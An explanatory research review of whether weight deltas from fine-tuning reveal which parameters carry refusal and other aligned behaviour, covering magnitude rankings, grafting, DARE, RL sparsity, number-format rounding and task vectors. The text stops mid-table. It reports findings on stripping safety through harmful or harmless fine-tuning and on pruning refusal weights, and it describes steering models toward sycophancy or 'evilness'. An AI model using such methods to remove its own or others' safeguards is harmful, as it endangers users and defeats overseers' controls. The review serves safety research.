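# Can Weight Changes from Fine-Tuning Show Which Parameters Carry an Aligned Behavior?

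## What a weight delta is and what it means for weights to carry a behavior

A weight delta is the difference between a neural network's weights before and after a stage of training. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and often somebody else trains it again for a particular job. Anyone who has the weights from before and after a stage can subtract one set from the other to see exactly how much each weight changed. The delta shows which weights changed while the model learned to refuse, but it doesn't by itself establish that those weights produce the refusals. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly on open-weight models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. They have also compared the delta with other scores, some based on the slope of a training loss and others on what breaks when parts of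 the model are removed.

### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers. The numbers in those tables are the model's weights, or parameters, and modern models have billions to trillions of them (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The lists the model computes as it processes a prompt are its activations. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

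Almost all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Some papers call the MLP a feed-forward network. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running representation that passes from layer to layer.

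Papers use the word "neuron" in at least two ways. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), it means one value in the middle step of an MLP, which is the most common use. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) use it for a single entry of a weight matrix in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) counts 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights. A claim that some percentage of "neurons" matters for safety is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition applies.

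Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a target (typically, how improbable the model made the correct next token). The gradient of the loss gives a slope for each weight, which describes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved very slightly. Each training step uses these slopes to nudge the weights toward a lower loss, and a run repeats this step many times. A slope is accurate only near the current weights, so it can be a very poor guide to the effect of a large change.

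Pretraining, the first stage, produces the base model by training it only to predict the next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In alignment training, developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback or a related method to favor the kinds of answer people prefer. This produces the aligned model, the chat version that most users see.

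Fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but for a large model this takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way to reduce the memory needed. It freezes an original weight matrix W and learns an addition BA, the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the inner dimension (the rank) is 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, while W has almost 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is initially unchanged.

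### Two deltas

W₀ denotes the weights of the base model, W₁ those of the aligned model and W₂ those of the later model, fine-tuned on a new task. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines the alignment delta as W₁ − W₀ and the later delta as W₂ − W₁. For example, if a weight is 0.120 in the base model, 0.123 in the aligned model and 0.118 in the later model, alignment training raised it by 0.003 and later fine-tuning lowered it by 0.005. Subtracting the base model's weight from the later model's would show only the net drop of 0.002.

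Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions, keep to a format, be helpful and refuse some requests. The alignment delta can be computed exactly, but it mixes the effects of all this training. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore also made a narrower delta by fine-tuning base models only on responses labeled safe in a safety dataset.

The delta also depends on which weights the trainer allowed to change. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices and froze the MLPs. In a model trained that way, the MLP delta is exactly zero, even if the MLPs contribute to the new behavior.

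### Why developers want to know

The practical worry that fine-tuning could compromise safety dates from 2023, when Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 models and OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned both in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. After fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave maximally harmful answers to 88.8% of harmful test requests, up from 1.8%.

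Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. After one pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the same share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. (The starting figures differ between datasets because each came with its own system prompt.) Dolly, a similar collection, did somewhat less damage. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations and did not decide between them. The model may forget its earlier training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training only for helpfulness makes the model less harmless.

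Others have since found the same effect in newer models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on grade-school math problems weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, caused a severe loss of refusals with only 100 harmless examples. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the training process itself was the cause. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the Alpaca and Dolly questions paired with the model's own answers. The resulting model was far less harmful than when it was trained on the datasets' original answers, so most of the harm seems to come from new content in the training data.

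Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers. Safety generally fell during the first passes through the data and then recovered. Two 8-billion-parameter models finished about as safe as they had started, and Qwen-3-4B, which had started rather unsafe, became safer.

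If a small set of weights carried the refusals, a developer could freeze that set and let customers train the rest. Some methods already assume that the alignment delta shows what needs protecting. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues test, treats the directions defined by the delta as the ones that matter for safety. If a LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them.

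### How researchers measure refusal

Most of these studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Researchers choose both the requests and the judge, the procedure that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, and counted only the fives as unsafe. Wei and colleagues took 100 requests from the public AdvBench set and counted every answer that lacked a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. Phrase matching also counts gibberish as unsafe, which can inflate the ASR in experiments that damage models on purpose.

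*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same outputs. On 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one classifier gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The cutoff also affected the result. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as Qi and colleagues do, gave 1.3%. Large differences held across judges, with all eight giving one attack an ASR at least 58 points higher than another's. But a difference of three or four points between two models may reflect the choice of judge or cutoff.

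The choice of test set can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on math problems, the model came out safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. They also found that the judge, Llama Guard 3, wrongly marked many answers unsafe when models they had trained on multiple-choice questions responded to harmful requests with a single letter.

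Scores also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning setup with different random seeds, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they are valid estimates of quantities that can be meaningfully compared. Papers that use different requests and judges rarely meet that condition, so comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

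### Four questions in one

"Which weights matter for refusal?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may want to know any of these things:

- Which weights did alignment training change? Update magnitude, the absolute size of the delta, answers this directly.
- Which weights does the behavior rely on now? Ablation tests this by removing or resetting weights and observing the model afterwards, and gradient attribution uses slopes to estimate the result without the removal.
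- Where would a small change disturb the behavior? Fisher information addresses this by measuring how strongly slight changes in the weights shift the model's output probabilities.
- Which weights will the next training run change? The gradient of the new task's loss gives an early indication, and the later delta gives the answer once the run is over.

The weights that change most during fine-tuning need not be the ones a behavior depends on. Guo and colleagues argue that a base model already has internal representations of harmful content from pretraining, and that alignment mainly connects them to refusals. If so, refusing a request depends on weights that recognize harm, which alignment training may have barely changed. Removing those weights could destroy the behavior even if their delta is close to zero. A weight may also have changed a lot for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as the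 model learning to write in bullet points.

Removing a weight also changes it much more than fine-tuning does. Ablation often sets a weight to zero, while a short training run may shift it by a small fraction of its value. A behavior could therefore depend heavily on a weight and still persist after any change as small as those made by fine-tuning.

The effect of the next training run is the hardest to predict from the aligned model alone, because it depends on data the model has not yet seen. Even the most sensitive weights are not damaged if training on the new task does not change them.

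### Sufficient, necessary or predictive

The claim that a set of weights carries a behavior can meet three standards of evidence, regardless of the score used to select the set. The set is sufficient for refusal if giving those weights their aligned values makes a non-refusing model refuse. It is necessary if removing those weights from the aligned model, or resetting them to their base values, makes the model stop refusing. It is useful for prediction if measurements of the set, made before or during later fine-tuning, can be used to predict which runs will weaken refusal and by how much.

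A set of weights can pass one of these tests and fail the others. If a model has two separate mechanisms that each produce refusals, either is sufficient but neither is necessary. Necessity alone doesn't show that weights are specific to refusals, because the matrix that turns the final activations into token probabilities is necessary for everything the model does. Wei and colleagues therefore looked for weights that scored high on refusals but not on general tasks. When they removed such weights, less than 3% of the total, refusals collapsed and general ability mostly survived, which is good evidence that the weights were necessary for refusing. Yet freezing the weights with high safety scores did little to protect the model during later fine-tuning, perhaps because training created new mechanisms that bypassed the old one.

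Guo and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity with activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. They copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one to see whether refusal returned, and from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one to see whether it disappeared. But an activation late in the network depends on all the weights before it, so a successful patch does not show which of those weights are responsible for the effect.

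A score can predict damage without identifying its cause. For instance, a high learning rate could enlarge the weight changes in one layer and independently weaken refusals elsewhere in the model. A developer might still find the large changes useful as a warning, but they would be a poor reason to freeze that layer.

All three standards require the behavior to be defined precisely. In *Perturbation Probing*, ablating 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. The model still complied with almost none of the prompts, so those neurons were necessary for a particular style of refusal but not for refusing.

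Refusal is only one aligned behavior. Researchers favor it because lists of harmful requests are easy to find and refusals are fairly easy to recognize, but Ponkshe and colleagues name helpfulness and honesty alongside harmlessness as aims of alignment training. A set of weights that passes every test for refusal could have no bearing on whether the model tells the truth. Refusal is also only a proxy for safety. Chouldechova and colleagues note growing doubts about treating the two as the same, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models complied with unsafe requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of the compliant answers were safe.

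## Update magnitude: which weights changed most

The simplest way to look for the weights behind a behavior is to rank them by how far training moved them. Each weight's score is its update magnitude, |W₁ − W₀|. To get a small candidate set, a researcher keeps the top 1% or 0.01%. Computing the scores requires only the weights from before and after training, without prompts or gradients. Researchers can also total the changes in each layer and rank the layers.

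The score doesn't measure how a weight change affects the rest of the network. A layer multiplies each weight by an input x, so a change of Δw alters the layer's output by Δw · x. If a weight moved by 0.002 but usually receives an input of 0.1, the change shifts the output by 0.0002. If another weight moved by only 0.0005 but usually receives an input of 10, the change shifts the output by 0.005, 25 times as much. So researchers still have to test whether the most-changed weights matter.

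### Grafting a few changed weights into the base model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced a test of sufficiency that they call grafting. They start from the base model, copy in the fine-tuned values of a chosen set of weights, and leave every other weight alone. If a mask γ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest, the grafted model is

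W_graft = W₀ + γ ⊙ (W_ft − W₀)

where W_ft is the fine-tuned model and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A mask of all ones gives back the fine-tuned model, and a mask of all zeros gives the base model. If a mask with very few ones performs almost as well as the fine-tuned model, then those few changes are sufficient for the skill, given the base values of everything else.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model far smaller than today's chat models, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Masks of at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task with the larger training sets. The average score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on one-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on two-sentence tasks. The grafted and fully fine-tuned models gave the same answer on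 at least 93% of test items for each one-sentence task and at least 86% for each two-sentence task.

However, Panigrahi and colleagues used the magnitude ranking only as a starting point for these masks. They took the 0.001% of weights that had moved most, then ran 100 steps of gradient descent on the mask itself, adding and removing weights to lower the loss on the task. When they skipped this search and kept the most-changed weights, small grafts did much worse. The final masks did share many weights with the top of the ranking, so magnitude was a reasonable first guess. But the search improved on that guess by using the task's labels, so it can't be done from the delta alone.

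The masks were also fairly specific to their tasks. In a model trained on several tasks together, the masks for different tasks overlapped little, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Grafting in the weights for some tasks helped with those tasks and closely related ones, but not with the others. A developer would want refusal weights to be similarly specific.

The result depended heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients move nearly as far as the others. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned models with AdamW, no sparse graft performed well. Sparse grafts worked again when they added a small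 penalty on the total absolute change during training. Developers rarely train chat models with such a penalty, so there is little reason to expect that 0.01% of the weights would suffice for refusal in one. The experiment did show that a tiny set of changes can be sufficient for a skill under favorable conditions.

### Dropping most of the changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, chose weights at random instead of ranking them. Their method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), sets each weight's change to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a change of 0.002 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.02, so its expected value is still 0.002. Each change is multiplied by an input and added into the layer's output, so the expected output also stays the same.

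They tried this on models that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, solve math problems or write code. Dropping 90% of the changes usually made little difference. Larger models could lose more of their changes with minimal effect, up to 99% at 70 billion parameters. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% of the changes made results noticeably worse.

DARE's surviving weights can reproduce the combined effect of the whole delta without being the weights that carry the skill. Similarly, a pollster can estimate a national vote from a random sample because the sample resembles the electorate, even though no voter in it is special.

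DARE has a sampling error. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) dropped 99% of the changes in BERT, another small and older model. Its score on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, fell from 56.24 to 4.25. Accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2 fell from 90.25% to 51.00%, about chance. They pointed out that the expected output is an average over many random draws, but anyone using DARE makes only one, and multiplying the few remaining changes by 100 makes that draw very noisy. They proved an error bound that grows with the rescaling factor and with the mean and variance of the products Δw · x.

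A simplified case shows why random dropping causes less error in wider layers. Suppose a layer has n inputs and the change at each one contributes the same amount to the output. Random dropping at rate p then gives a typical relative error of √(p / ((1 − p)n)). At p = 0.99, this is about 36% for a layer with 768 inputs and 16% for one with 4,096. In real models the contributions differ in size and sign, which makes the error larger.

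Deng and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by multiplying the remaining weight changes by less than 100. Choosing the factor on validation data raised BERT's scores to 48.96 on CoLA and 85.64% on SST-2. The size of the changes also matters. Yu and colleagues found that changes from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) mostly stayed within 0.002. DARE stopped working on models that had gone through further pretraining, where changes reached about 0.03.

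Deng and colleagues tested whether keeping the largest changes works better than keeping a random selection. They also tested a score that multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input. Random selection generally did better than either, especially when they dropped nearly all the changes. The two rankings did better when the changes were large and retraining the model was not an option. If the largest changes reliably carried the skill, keeping them should nearly always beat keeping a random selection.

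### Why both results can be true

Several different small sets of weight changes can each be sufficient for a skill. Suppose we split a delta at random into ten equal parts. If DARE works at p = 0.9, each part is sufficient once its changes are multiplied by ten. The parts have no weights in common, and none is necessary, because the model keeps the skill without any one of them. Grafting shows that one particular set is sufficient, but this doesn't show that the skill is located there.

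Grafting copies the chosen weights' trained values, while DARE enlarges the changes it keeps well beyond what training produced. Dropping a third of the changes without rescaling does harm, so the combined size of the delta matters even when most of the individual changes are dispensable.

Removing a weight's change is also different from removing the weight. When Yu and colleagues set 10% of a fine-tuned model's weights to zero, its performance dropped close to zero. Similarly, when Panigrahi and colleagues kept a chosen set of weights and zeroed the rest, even sets containing 90% of the model failed without retraining. A skill can therefore depend heavily on weights that fine-tuning barely changed, as Guo and colleagues argue for the weights used to recognize harmful requests.

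These experiments did not test grafting or DARE on refusal. Refusing is simpler than solving math problems, so a small set of weight changes might be enough to produce it. Even then, we would not know how many other sets would work equally well.

### Sparse updates under reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes almost every weight a little, so researchers need a ranking to pick out a small set. Reinforcement learning, which often follows it in alignment training, seemed to change only a small set of weights, which could be identified without any ranking. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

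Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning changed about 5% to 30% of the weights, including 14% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

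Developers use several of the seven training methods to make models give the answers people prefer. One of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without requiring it to write new ones. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version.

The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The changes also had nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Rank counts how many independent directions a matrix has, and a matrix can have full rank with very few nonzero entries. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, though only 0.02% of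 its entries are nonzero. LoRA's low-rank addition, by contrast, can change every entry of a matrix, but only along a few directions.

The researchers then tested whether different runs change the same weights. If the second run changed 36.7% of all weights, chance alone would make it cover about 36.7% of those the first run changed. The real overlaps were well above that, even when the runs used different data and a different algorithm:

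| What differed between the runs | Share of the first run's changed weights that the second also changed | Share of the second run's changed weights that the first also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (chance: 36.7%) | 60.6% (chance: 36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (chance: 14.6%) | 67.1% (chance: 36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (chance: 23.0%) | 33.2% (chance: 12.9%) |

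Mukherjee and colleagues called the changed weights a subnetwork and tested whether training it alone would be enough. They repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but froze every weight outside the subnetwork. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. The new models scored slightly higher on average than those from the original runs, with 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. Their weights were also nearly the same, with 94.0% matching to within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

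This demanding test suggests that the other weights did not have to change. But the researchers could identify the subnetwork only after the first run, and the weights they froze had barely changed in that run. The result therefore doesn't show that this particular subnetwork was necessary, since training a different set of weights might have taught the model the same thing.

They thought the main cause was training data that resembles what the model would write itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without). This explanation fits with Fraser and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on its own answers did much less harm to its safety.

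### How number formats hide small changes

Many of the "unchanged" weights had received updates too small to show up in the saved file. Developers commonly store models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with seven bits for the fraction. Those seven bits divide the range between each power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, so the steps get wider as the numbers get larger. A change shows up only if it moves a weight far enough to round to a different value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly |w|/256, where |w| is the weight's absolute value.

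Suppose training raises two weights, one at 0.01 and the other at 0.5, by 0.0001 each. The smallest change bf16 can record is about 0.00004 for the first weight, so its stored value changes. For the second, it is about 0.002, or 20 times the increase, so the stored value stays at exactly 0.5. Subtracting the old bf16 file from the new one would show a change only in the first weight, even though training moved both by the same amount. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits, would record both changes.

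Rounding can also distort the top of a magnitude ranking. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a true change of slightly over 0.002 on a weight of 0.5 would appear as 0.004, nearly twice its real size. Since fine-tuning changes are mostly within 0.002, a few large weights could rank near the top mainly because of rounding.

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this because its steps are so small. Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, usually moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, and found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. At 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes. The median weight in the five models they examined was between about 0.010 and 0.018, so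 most weights need at least that many steps.

They also found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same bf16 value before and after it. In the usual setup, the training software keeps a second copy of the weights in FP32, where small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the bf16 value. If training uses only bf16, rounding discards each small change.

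*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared number formats on the same training run of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Between consecutive weight synchronizations, 99.5% of the FP32 values changed, compared with 2.4% in FP16 (a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits), 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in the coarser FP8. The gap between FP32 and bf16 also appeared in five kinds of reinforcement learning, and at least 98% of bf16 values stayed the same in models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. These figures cover only one or a few steps, so they are much lower than the share of weights that change over a whole run.

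Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested what happens when training itself uses FP32. The models performed just as well as the bf16 ones, but their weight changes were no longer sparse at all. So the sparsity wasn't what made reinforcement learning work. The result also suggests that the tiny changes rounding removes aren't needed for performance. (In the same experiments, the overall size of the weight changes was only weakly related to how much a model forgot.)

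In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights, including only those whose stored bf16 value was identical before and after training. They argued that a fixed cutoff of 0.00001 is unreliable because the spacing between bf16 values depends on the size of the weight. Near 0.001, for instance, neighboring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the cutoff can miss a change that bf16 records. By their count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two kinds of training therefore remains under the better measurement, although sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, was lower in several models than earlier figures had suggested. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes crossed the rounding threshold, the sparsity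 largely disappeared.

The optimizer can alter the count of changed weights even more than the number format does. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning using both AdamW and plain SGD. On math problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8 with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW, yet AdamW visibly changed about 9% of the weights and SGD only about 0.01%. This is probably because AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, pushing more of them over the rounding threshold, while under SGD those steps stay tiny and are lost to rounding.

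Changing the optimizer made the "subnetwork" hundreds of times smaller with no loss in performance, so the number of changed weights is a poor estimate of how many weights a skill needs. The finding of nearly full rank also depends on the optimizer, since the effective rank of Qwen3-8B's changes was about 70% lower with SGD. In this later paper, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to near-zero updates that vanish in rounding.

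### What rounding does not explain

Both kinds of model are typically saved in bf16, so rounding alone can't explain the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning must also make smaller changes before rounding. This is partly because it uses lower learning rates, and partly because the model learns from its own answers, so each step only needs to make some of them a little more likely and others less so. Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on how far such a step can shift the model's output probabilities, and showed that under certain conditions this also limits how far the weights can move.

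The location of the visible changes also needs explaining. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in at least one. In the layer they report in detail, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the weight matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed bands along particular rows or columns. In a separate run, the bands appeared early and stayed in the same places as training continued.

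Their explanation is that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the changes. To test this, they identified "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified, low-rank version of each matrix. They use these as a stand-in for the weights where a small change would disturb the model most. Reinforcement learning visibly changed fewer of the principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were initially small.

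Some of this pattern could still come from rounding. All five runs began with the same weights, so the same small weights had the lowest thresholds for a visible change in every run. Even if the true changes fell at random, the visible ones would overlap more than a chance baseline that treats all weights alike would predict. Many principal weights are also large, which makes changes to them harder to see. A fairer test would compare weights of similar size, or compare the full FP32 changes across runs.

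In a more direct test, Zhu and colleagues rotated or rearranged the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing its outputs, then repeated the training. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. This is good evidence that the location of the changes depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, even when the model's behavior is the same. But a rotation also alters which weights are large and which are small, so the test can't fully separate Zhu and colleagues' explanation from one based on rounding.

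They also trained models while freezing different sets of weights, which they chose from the pretrained model alone, before any reinforcement learning. Freezing large principal weights and training the remaining 70% or so of the model gave results close to ordinary training. Training only the principal half of the weights worked worst. The set of weights that could be trained successfully was therefore much larger than the few that visibly change in many runs. Rounding may have contributed here too, since it hides small updates to large weights when the model runs in bf16.

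So precision explains much of why so many weights look untouched, but probably not all of the pattern in where the visible changes fall. The row and column bands, and their persistence during training, are the strongest sign that something else is involved. Zhu and colleagues found similar patterns in models trained on human preferences, including a Llama 3 model trained with DPO, but they did not test whether the changed weights were related to refusal.

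### What an unchanged weight can reveal

If a weight has exactly the same value in two models' bf16 files, it cannot cause any difference between the models when they run in bf16, so any new behavior must come from the weights whose stored values differ. Copying all of those weights into the earlier model would reproduce the later model exactly. Together they are therefore sufficient by definition, but this doesn't show which of them matter.

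A weight with the same bf16 value before and after fine-tuning may still have changed, since an FP32 copy may contain a change too small to appear in bf16. The behavior may also depend on an unchanged weight, since refusals may rely on something the weight already did after pretraining.

The list of unchanged weights in the full alignment delta is usually too short to help much. Alignment training normally includes supervised fine-tuning, and in the models Zhu and colleagues examined, that stage alone changed more than 80% of the weights. A developer can get a much shorter list of changed weights by comparing the model just before and just after reinforcement learning. But this narrower delta leaves out any refusals the model had already learned from example answers.

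## Task vectors: the direction of the weight change

A magnitude ranking scores each weight's change separately, but a behavior may depend on how the changes combine. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it passes on any pair of numbers unchanged. Training then lowers all four weights by 0.5. The input (1, 1) now produces (0, 0), while the input (1, −1) still produces (1, −1). This difference comes from the four changes acting together, and a magnitude ranking would not show it because every weight moved by the same amount.

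Researchers describe such a pattern as a direction. They treat the whole delta, written as one list of numbers, as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. The arrow's length is the overall size of the change. They compare two arrows by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.00001 for ten billion weights, so unrelated deltas are almost always close to perpendicular.

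### Adding and subtracting a delta

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called a delta used in this way a task vector. If τ is the delta and W the weights to be edited, they build a new model as

W_new = W + λτ

where λ is a scaling factor that they choose on validation data. Starting from the original model, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

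"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Fine-tuning the model on toxic online comments made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic comments also removed the toxic outputs, but raised perplexity above ten billion, which made the model useless.

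Subtracting task vectors also worked on CLIP, a family of image models. In the largest one, average accuracy on eight target tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs, fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding the vectors for two tasks to the original model produced a single model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight vectors produced one with 91.2% of the accuracy of eight separate models. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to each other, except for similar tasks such as reading digits, which may be why they interfered so little.

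The random-vector comparison shows that the size of a change doesn't explain its effect. But it is a weak test, because a random direction in such a large space does very little to a model. A vector can easily outperform a random one and still mix toxicity with other things, such as the style of internet comments. The small rise in perplexity suggests that this mixing did little damage in GPT-2. However, *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the experiment on the larger Llama-2-7B and found that plain task vectors could not remove much toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge. Removing the components that the toxic vector shared with seven unrelated fine-tuned models made subtraction work better.

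### Subtracting a model with the opposite trait

Contrastive weight steering removes shared components in a simpler way. Its developers fine-tune two copies of a model on answers to the same kind of questions. One copy learns from answers that display a trait, and the other from answers that display its opposite. They then take the difference:

w = W₊ − W₋

If both copies also learned to write shorter paragraphs, that change largely cancels out. The developers produce the answers by telling a model in its system prompt to show the trait or its opposite, and they delete this prompt before training. They fine-tune with LoRA.

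They steered models toward and away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a trait they called evilness. They compared the results with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, weight steering changed the content of answers more, while activation steering mainly changed their tone. Weight steering for evilness also carried over better to multiple-choice questions about ethics. When the model reasoned before answering, activation steering more often produced a final answer that contradicted the reasoning.

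In the test closest to alignment damage, the developers trained a model on grade-school math problems, none of which it refused, then tried to make it refuse harmful questions phrased like math problems. A weight vector built from a few blatantly harmful questions made the model refuse, while activation steering with the same data failed. Mixing refusals of those blatant questions into the math training also generalized surprisingly far, so the vector may have had little advantage over ordinary training.

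The developers checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, so steering could have damaged abilities they didn't measure. The vectors may also reflect only a crude, obvious version of each trait, because the training answers came from a model prompted to act out that trait.

A contrastive vector can also help examine someone else's fine-tuning. The developers measured the cosine between an evilness vector and the deltas of other fine-tuned models. With a few exceptions, this separated models trained on data known to cause broad misbehavior from control models, without requiring a prompt that triggered the misbehavior. Other researchers score individual training examples by how far they push a model along such a direction.

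### The main directions within a delta

A task vector treats the whole delta as one direction. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the delta of a single weight matrix into several, ordered by how strongly each affects the layer's output. For example, suppose training changed four weights by these amounts, in thousandths:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 3 | 1 |
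| Second output | 1 | 3 |

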